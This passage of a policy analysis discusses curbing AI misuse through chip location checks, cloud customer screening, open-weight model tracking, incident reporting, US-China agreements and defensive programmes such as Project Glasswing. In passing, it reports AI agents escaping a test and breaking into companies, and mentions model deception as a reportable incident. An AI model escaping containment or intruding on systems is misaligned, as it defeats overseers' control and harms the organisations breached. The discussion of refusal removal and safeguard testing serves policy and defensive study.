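Nvidia has already built part of what a location check requires. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Installation is optional, however, and smugglers have no reason to install it.

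The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the secretary could choose periodic audits or another permitted mechanism instead of location checks by signal delay. An earlier version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted regular certificates from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips.

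Within the same year, the secretary would have to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, or when they found signs of tampering. That duty may matter more than the choice of mechanism, because a company that loses track of its chips can currently keep quiet about it.

Rehman, who writes as a layperson, makes two criticisms that the bill's text supports. "Periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a dishonest owner may have time to bring chips back or borrow some before an audit. The deadlines have also slipped. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms, and stronger ones might now arrive about four years after the law passes, when many of today's chips will be close to retirement.

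On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would newly require businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on the bill within days. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the tracking requirement has a good chance of becoming law.

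### Objections from chipmakers and foreign buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Both may be right, because Nvidia can probably build a location check, but nobody has tested one on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to beat it.

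The cost to chipmakers is a weak objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while a single order from a Chinese broker has been worth $120 million. The cost to the government is a bigger concern, because somebody has to investigate the alarms that location checks produce, and BIS is short of staff and modern technology.

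Privacy critics compare the plan to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal for a chip that would have let the government read encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress replies, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), that a delay check gives only a rough location and no access to the data on the chip. That answer is convincing for data centres, whose locations are seldom secret, but would be less so for chips in private homes, which the bill's supporters do not need to cover.

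The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location software could make American chips easier to attack. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the check would be a software update that adds no hardware weaknesses. The update could still add software weaknesses. That risk depends on how much the new program can do, because a program that only signs a number and returns it is easier to secure than one that can change how the chip runs.

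Foreign buyers may fear that second kind. In July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips contain a kill switch, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that neither a delay check nor the bill requires a kill switch. But buyers have some reason for distrust, since IAPS itself suggests that regulators could one day disable or slow chips that fail a location check, and Washington cut foreigners off from two AI models overnight in June 2026.

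Supporters reply that location checks could increase foreign sales, because officials who can see where chips are have less reason to refuse a licence. This could help buyers in Malaysia or Thailand, who now need licences because of the smuggling risk. But a government that doesn't want the US government to know where its chips are would gain nothing, and may prefer Huawei's chips even if they perform worse.

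### Checks on cloud customers

A cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips a customer uses and for how long. It often doesn't know what the customer is computing. From its billing records it can estimate the total amount of computation, C:

C = P × u × s × n

P is a chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed the customer uses, s is the number of seconds and n is the number of chips. A customer who runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their top speed performs about 10^24 operations. Training a model like Kimi K2.5 would take that customer about six months, which a provider could easily notice. If the customer moved to a new provider every month, no provider would see more than a sixth of the total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as banks do about fraud.

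In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to tell the department when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks rested on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule on either.

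Congress has since considered a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026)). A company that files a report may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't. The licence rule of November 2026 gives data centres a stronger reason to find out who their large Chinese customers are. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would oblige the department to require licences for remote access, so a later administration could not simply drop that requirement.

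A name on an account may belong to a front company. Better checks establish who owns the customer and whether its business explains its use of chips. A small biology laboratory with an enormous computing bill, for example, would attract questions. Avellar and Grunewald concede that a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the use. They also note that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need much computing power.

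That last weakness becomes more serious after a developer publishes a model's weights. Somebody who rents a single server to run the model looks like thousands of other small customers, and somebody who owns a server has no provider who could notice. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the renters, but cloud companies would also have to examine many innocent customers. Inspecting what customers compute would reveal more than counting chips, but it would also expose patient records and trade secrets to the provider. Billing records expose much less private information, but they don't show what the computing is for.

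### Following models after release

In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models for signs of danger instead of restricting them immediately. Testing is the easiest part of this monitoring, because government testers can download a published model, remove its refusals and run it for as long as they want without asking the developer. AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, needed no cooperation from Moonshot.

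Such a test measures what the model can do on that day with the testers' tools. Other people will later fine-tune the model and connect it to better software, so the result is a minimum estimate of its abilities, and testers need to repeat the test. If they find a danger, they can at least warn hospitals or software companies about what attackers can now do.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face publish download counts, which give a rough idea of a model's popularity but are a bad measure of its use. One company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, and a single download can supply a service with a million users. The counts also leave out copies passed between friends or over BitTorrent.

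The sites also show many of the modified versions of a model, because people who upload one usually name the original. When they don't, researchers can compare the weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a modified copy's weights are almost identical to the original's, while models trained separately have unrelated weights. Someone can disguise a copy by rearranging the network's units in a way that leaves its answers unchanged, so a good comparison has to account for such rearrangement.

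A model's behaviour can also reveal that it was copied. In 2024 Stanford students released a model, Llama 3-V. Users noticed that it could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, an unusual skill that a Chinese team had taught its own model, MiniCPM, with unpublished data. The students apologised and withdrew their model. Distillation is harder to trace by comparing weights, because the new model has its own weights.

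All these methods need a public copy or at least a public service. Security researchers sometimes find private ones by accident. In January 2026 SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 computers running Ollama, a popular program for operating open-weight models, were open to anyone on the internet. Most of their owners had misconfigured them. That kind of search can't find a criminal who configures the same program properly.

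Governments could monitor the spread of models more closely if hosting sites had to identify everyone who downloads one. That would put researchers and hobbyists on a government list, and in the United States it would invite comparison with Lamont v. Postmaster General, the 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring people to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The list would also no longer show everyone who had the model once a registered user shared the file. Officials probably can't usefully collect more than download totals and information about public modifications.

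### Reporting incidents

Developers of the most capable models already have to report some incidents. Those that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, within 5 days, and a death within 10. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours.

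The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into two companies in July 2026 without any reported injury, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell the state. A law meant to give early warning should cover near misses, as aviation reporting does, but this one mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm.

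Much of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI revealed the July break-ins itself. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It had discovered the attacks by monitoring its own service. Volunteers also collect cases in the AI Incident Database, which has well over 1,000 entries, mostly from news stories. The database shows what kinds of things go wrong, but a rise in entries may only mean that journalists are paying more attention. California's reports are confidential, and the state will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027.

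Companies have a reason to report as little as possible, since an honest report can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Confidentiality reduces their fear of these consequences but keeps the details from outside researchers. Officials could address both concerns by publishing the technical cause of an incident without naming the company, as long as the details don't identify it.

None of these duties covers a person who runs an open-weight model at home. The developer doesn't see the misuse, and the user won't report it. The victim might report the attack, because many countries require companies to report serious cyberattacks, but usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI. A phishing email written by a local copy of Llama looks the same as one written by a hosted model or a skilled person. In the Addis Ababa case, investigators learned which models the hacker had used from his working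 files. Without those files, an attack using an open-weight model on his own machine would probably have left no sign of AI.

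## Agreements between states

A government can license, inspect and fine only the companies within its jurisdiction. If it restricts a model, a developer in another country can still publish the weights of an equivalent model, sell a copy to a single buyer or host the model for customers anywhere. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro weakened Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 in this way.

Attackers can go to whichever country has the most lenient AI systems. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *AI risks from non-state actors*. The purpose of an agreement between states would be to leave attackers no lenient supplier. It would need to cover the publication of AI systems above all, since nobody can recall a published file.

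### When two states would hold back

Suppose two states each have a developer that could publish a model useful to terrorists. Using invented numbers, a state that publishes alone gains 3, because foreign companies build on its model and its developers gain influence. If both publish, they share the users and each gains 1. Whether one or both publish, each state also loses 2, because attackers anywhere can download the model and use it against either country. A second, equivalent model adds no further harm.

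| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: 1 |
| A publishes | A: 1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Publishing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore publish and get −1, although each would get 0 if neither published. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

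The deal is easier to sustain because the states face the same choice with every new generation of models. If A breaks it, B can publish its own next model. A then gains 1 once and loses 1 in each later round, so a government that looks more than two rounds ahead does better by keeping the deal. But the threat of later losses does not deter a government that expects one breakthrough to settle the whole competition.

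Restraint also gets easier as the danger grows. If publication would cost each state 5, a state that publishes alone ends up with −2, so it should hold back if it expects the other to do so. If it expects the other to publish, it should still publish, because the harm will come anyway and it can at least win some users (−4 instead of −5). The outcome then depends on trust. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back, a the gain from publishing alone, s the gain when both publish, and H the harm. If H is greater than a, holding back is the better choice when:

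p > s / (s + H − a)

A state needs to be only 33% sure of the other if the harm is 5, but 67% sure if the harm is 3.5.

An agreement between states not to publish model weights may in practice need less trust than one on weapons that can be built in secret, because everyone can see when weights become public. If one state publishes, its rival can do the same the next day. The weak point is each government's control over its own developers, since a leak or one defiant company breaks the agreement whatever the government intended.

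Real states also differ more than A and B do. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Beijing worries that American firms will develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and logistics exposed. Beijing could therefore see American restraint as a threat unless Chinese defenders get access to the tools too. The same worry gives Beijing a reason to support rules on misuse, but it also sees AI agents as a chance to overtake its rivals. It will probably pursue both aims.

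Every additional state with a capable developer makes an agreement more fragile, because a release in any one state is enough to break it. If each of ten states had a 95% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all ten keep it would be about 60%. A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers today, but as training gets cheaper, developers in more states can reach the same capability, and an agreement to control it has to include those states too.

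### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of an AI treaty often take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 as a model. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963.

Nuclear controls focus on scarce materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI chips as the equivalent of uranium. Chips are scarce and easy to count, but the number needed for a given capability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant because it depends on physics.

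IAEA inspectors work rather like auditors. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements:

M = B + R − S − E

B is the stock at the beginning of the period, R is what the plant received, S is what it sent out, E is the stock inspectors find at the end, and M is the amount missing. The same calculation works for a data centre. If it had 100,000 chips, received 20,000, sent out 5,000 and now has 112,000, then 3,000 are missing. Chips are easier to audit than uranium in one respect, because they have serial numbers, whereas some uranium always sticks to the pipes.

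The sum can't detect the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and M stays at zero. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Inspectors also have to find sites that nobody declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that their routine visits had missed. Michael O'Hanlon, in a reply to Chan, expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers lack a large, distinctive footprint. That is true of a server running a downloaded model, but less true of frontier training. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment.

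Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would use the developer's record of the training to repeat small parts of it and check whether the fingerprints matched. Rival states would need chips that the owner can't tamper with and a secure site where inspectors could repeat the work without taking the model away. The scheme could show that a declared data centre was not training a forbidden model, but not where copies of an existing model had gone.

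Nuclear suppliers cooperate too. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded with common rules on sales, and the Soviet Union took part from the beginning. Chipmaking equipment has even fewer suppliers, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan already restrict its export. But these restrictions target China instead of including it as a partner, which gives China a reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, a suppliers' agreement that excludes China will be much less effective.

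Enforcement has been the hardest part of nuclear control. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite heavy pressure. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Trump was still raising Iran's nuclear ambitions with Xi Jinping in November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In these cases, strong states were trying to restrain weaker ones. Nobody could force the United States or China to obey an AI treaty without suffering unacceptable losses, so the treaty would hold only while both countries found it worthwhile.

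For that reason, a closer precedent may be the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, and both checked what left the factory. Inspectors could similarly count chips leaving a factory. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

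Zheng Lefeng, who also replied to Chan, draws a more modest lesson from nuclear history. The nuclear rules made each government responsible for the companies and people on its territory, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that controls on materials would work for AI and would focus on preventing the most catastrophic uses. National responsibility could apply even to model weights, since a state can promise to stop its developers from publishing a certain kind of model, though this would help only with capabilities that nobody had already published.

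### American and Chinese talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019. In essays from those talks, American and Chinese participants discuss terrorists and criminals, whom both governments have reason to fear. One of them, Chan, proposes common guidelines on what models may answer about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons, an exchange of information on people who try to misuse AI, and an emergency hotline.

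The guidelines would work for hosted models, but users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. To end safety arbitrage, the guidelines would also have to limit the publication of weights, but China's policy favours open release.

Sharing information has a different problem, because some attackers work for one of the two governments. In 2025, Anthropic caught hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state, and it could hardly have warned Beijing about them through such a scheme. Sharing information would work better against ordinary criminals and terrorists. Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, recommends starting small, with both countries filtering AI answers about chemistry and biology and their regulators holding limited technical exchanges.

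A hotline requires the least of either side. Chan imagines terrorists attacking one country and making it look as if the other did it. A quick call could clear up the confusion before the attacked country retaliates.

Official talks have been slower. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 without substantive results. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, but The Next Web reported that the meeting produced no schedule, working group or signed text. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued in July that talks could still give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

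In September, China and the United States held an AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said analysts valued the new working groups. The White House said both countries would now call the technology "super intelligence", but China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still used "artificial intelligence".

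It was unclear from the start which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

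These details matter because warning another state about an AI incident means admitting a failure. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Without a prompt warning, China might think the United States had attacked it. But the company would first have to admit the failure to the US government, which would then have to admit it to China. Officials are more likely to give the warning if they have agreed in advance on what they must report.

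Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually help the two governments limit publication, because they would need to agree on which models are dangerous.

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

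The military promise is hard to verify because outsiders can't see whether an officer made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation. The two governments have not announced any limits on what their companies may publish. In the table's terms, they have made it easier to talk about the harm but haven't yet agreed to withhold anything.

### Cooperation among safety institutes

Government testers in friendly countries work together more closely. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and others launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Members have run joint tests, partly to learn why two laboratories get different results from the same model. Small differences in the instructions or software that testers give a model can change its score, so a treaty limiting capabilities would need a common test. The American and British institutes also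 examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

China is not a member of the network, although its researchers have their own AI safety association. The institutes also can't block a release. They could supply the technical evidence for an agreement, but governments would have to decide what to do with it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to restrain each other even without a treaty, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training and, if necessary, escalating to bombing data centres. This threat is meant to deter the attempt, as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends agreed steps of escalation, some openness about data centres, and building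 them far from cities. The main objection is that a bid for dominance, unlike a nuclear strike, looks much like ordinary AI research. A state could attack too early and start a war over a harmless project, or wait until sabotage no longer helps. The paper lists defining the thresholds among the problems with no purely technical solution. The threat would also do little to control open-weight models, because destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the copies elsewhere.

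### Countries that depend on others' models

Most countries have no frontier developer and rely on American or Chinese models. They had no say when the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer or the developer's government objects. A ban on strong open-weight models would remove these countries' main protection against foreign control.

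Open weights protect a country from losing the AI it already has, but the protection is incomplete. The country still needs chips to run the model, and the United States may restrict those. The model may also contain hidden flaws that local engineers can't find. And the country may still fall behind, since the developer may stop publishing new models, or China may start refusing licences under Announcement No. 48.

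Dependent countries can also suffer badly from misuse. Qi points out that many developing countries are especially exposed to AI-enabled cybercrime and misinformation and lack the means to deal with them. He wants the United States and China to cooperate in helping these countries build the capacity to respond, and warns that broad restrictions could widen the technology gap. These countries therefore have strong reasons to want open models but also to fear their misuse.

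An agreement that only took models away would probably look to customer countries like a cartel of two suppliers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. An AI agreement could similarly offer reliable access to hosted models and forbid either supplier to cut off a whole country without notice and a stated reason. The suppliers could also place copies in data centres on the customer's territory, under joint guard, to keep the service running during a political dispute. This would increase the risk of theft, and some countries might still prefer a copy of their own.

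## Preparing society for capabilities that will spread

A country can prepare for the misuse of AI without other governments' agreement and without knowing who has which models. For example, a hospital with a working generator can keep treating patients through a power cut, whatever caused it. Preparation therefore depends less on controlling the spread of AI than any of the other tools do, but it takes a lot of money and time.

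### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues call this approach adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. An adaptive measure changes something in society other than the models and their users.

Avoidance makes people less likely to attempt a harmful use, either because they can't get something they need for it or because they fear punishment. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage once an attempt has succeeded.

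The paper covers, among other threats, a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Avoidance could include agreements between countries to track and prosecute such groups, and better detection of intruders before they act. For defence, the grid's operator could use AI to find and fix flaws in its own software, and share warning signs with other operators. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims and regular drills in restarting the grid.

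Remedies can greatly limit the harm from an attack. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored it within hours, largely because engineers could drive to the substations and work the switches by hand. A fully automated grid would have been harder to restart. Such remedies also help after a storm or an ordinary fault, so money spent on them isn't wasted if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people feared.

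*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, compares adaptation to AI with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. In Great Britain they fell from about 7,500 in 1970 to about 1,600 in 2023. The example shows that adaptation can work very well but can take half a century.

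### How long society is exposed

Toner's adaptation buffer sets a deadline for defenders. Let B be its length in months, from a clear warning of a capability to its wide availability, and D the number of months defenders need, counted from the same warning. If D is greater than B, society is exposed for:

E = D − B

Otherwise the defences are ready in time and E is zero.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that serious flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, take two weeks on average to patch. Suppose a software company spends a month searching its code and two weeks on the patch, and its customers take another month to install it. D is then 2.5 months, so even a buffer of 4 months leaves six weeks to spare.

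The result is much worse for open-source software, where AI finds flaws far faster than volunteers can fix them. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot published a model with similar hacking ability on 4 November, so B was about 7 months. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) quotes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, they had patched 629 out of 5,087, according to the updated dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

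That is about 100 patches a month. At this pace, patching the remaining 4,458 flaws would take another 45 months, which makes D about 52 months and E about 45.

This is too gloomy as a forecast, because some of the reports are false alarms or duplicates, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and can deal with the most dangerous flaws first. Between the two dates, Anthropic also widened what it counts. But even if maintainers worked five times as fast, some known flaws would stay unfixed for nine months after the capability had spread.

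Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers or governments can delay the spread of a capability, or researchers can give an earlier warning, for example by testing how much a model that is still private helps novices make a biological weapon. Public investment instead shortens D, by paying for people to write and test patches and replace old equipment.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the two can work together. Defenders fix 1,000 flaws at an even pace, starting on the day of the warning. The last column adds up the months that each flaw stays open after the capability has spread, which is 1,000 × (D − B)² / 2D.

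| Policy | B | D | Months of exposure | Total months that flaws stay open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 12 | 8 | 2,667 |
| A three-month restriction | 7 | 12 | 5 | 1,042 |
| Investment that halves D | 4 | 6 | 2 | 333 |
| Both | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The restriction shortens the exposure by 38% but cuts the total in the last column by 61%, because it removes the months when the most flaws would have been open. The restriction helps only if defenders use the extra time. If they waited for the capability to spread before starting, the total would be 6,000 with or without the restriction.

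A restriction can also make D longer. If only a few dozen companies are allowed to use the best model for finding flaws, everyone else has to defend themselves with weaker tools. So a restriction works best when it is short and exempts many defenders. A short restriction also avoids some of the objections to extraordinary intervention, provided the government does end it.

### Early access for defenders

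The largest attempt to use the buffer so far is Project Glasswing. At launch, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

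After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Techzine reported that in June Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries, including energy, water and health care providers.

By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), more than 33,000 of these were serious. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Both figures count flaws found, and the survey figure doesn't show how many the partners fixed.

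Critics have focused on the project's open-source part, which outsiders can check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, against 1,654 duplicates. The company, which sells information about software flaws, also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the dangerous flaws, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

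Part of this criticism is fair, but the German site KIberblick compared VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's figures in *Glasswing* (2026) and concluded that some of the claims rest on a misreading. The dashboard lists 629 patches, nearly three times VulnCheck's number, and neither figure includes fixes that companies like Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. The low number of exploited flaws is hard to interpret, since attackers never use most known flaws anyway. It may mean that most of these flaws were unimportant, or that people patched them in time.

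Maintainers can't keep up, and some have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites a study of widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing, puts more emphasis on repairs. By June its security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. Companies using such a tool usually fix their own code with paid staff, while an open-source project has to wait for a volunteer, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's tool is a hundred times better than Anthropic's. For open-source projects, OpenAI pays security researchers to check each finding and prepare the patch before a maintainer sees it. The first five-day effort led to dozens of accepted patches.

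AI can also write patches, which should shorten D, but The Hacker News cites research showing that these patches can introduce new security risks. Somebody still has to review them, often the same overworked maintainers.

In October Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access for vetted security teams. On a test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards for the most restricted level blocked 46. At the next level, for teams that carry out authorised attacks on their clients' systems, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Teams that imitate attackers need nearly everything an attacker would want, so safety at that level depends on vetting users properly and noticing if somebody steals their account.

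### Hospitals, utilities and small agencies

Large technology companies were always likely to defend themselves, but a small town's water utility may have no security specialist and decades-old equipment. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) reported a wave of apparently AI-assisted attacks on US water systems. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in free use of its models. Teams found and fixed flaws while the water kept running, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*.

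In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning was in effect a public estimate of how much of the buffer remained. The signatories sell many of the defences they recommend, so their warning calls for some caution, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro about ten weeks later.

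A week after the letter, OpenAI pledged $1 billion to help essential services use its security tools. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) lists water, electricity, local government, banking and non-profits among the beneficiaries. The pledge covers training, technical support and discounted access, so its value depends partly on the prices OpenAI sets for its own products. OpenAI also offers its defensive tools to every verified US government body at half price.

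The plan includes a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that shares warnings among thousands of state and local bodies and helps them respond to attacks. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, says staff will help a first group of public agencies and water systems find flaws, decide which ones matter and fix them. This is probably more useful than access alone, because a utility without a specialist can do little with a list of 500 possible flaws.

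Public money has been less reliable. In 2021 Congress approved $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, about as much as OpenAI alone has now pledged. In 2024 ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, announced more than $50 million for tools that help hospitals patch their equipment. It also helped fund a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which offered nearly $30 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair flaws automatically. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

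In September 2025 the federal government stopped funding MS-ISAC, which then had to charge its members. A year later a private company was paying to bring AI tools to the same organisations. The August letter asks governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act.

### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, the best-known defence is to check who is buying DNA. Many companies make DNA to order, and someone who wanted to build a virus from a published genetic sequence would probably need to buy from one of them or use a machine that makes DNA. A company that screens orders compares each one with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If part of an order matches, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want it.

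Since 2009, an industry group whose members say they make up about 80% of the market has voluntarily screened orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that don't screen have lower costs and can deliver faster, so those that do are at a disadvantage unless the law requires everyone to screen.

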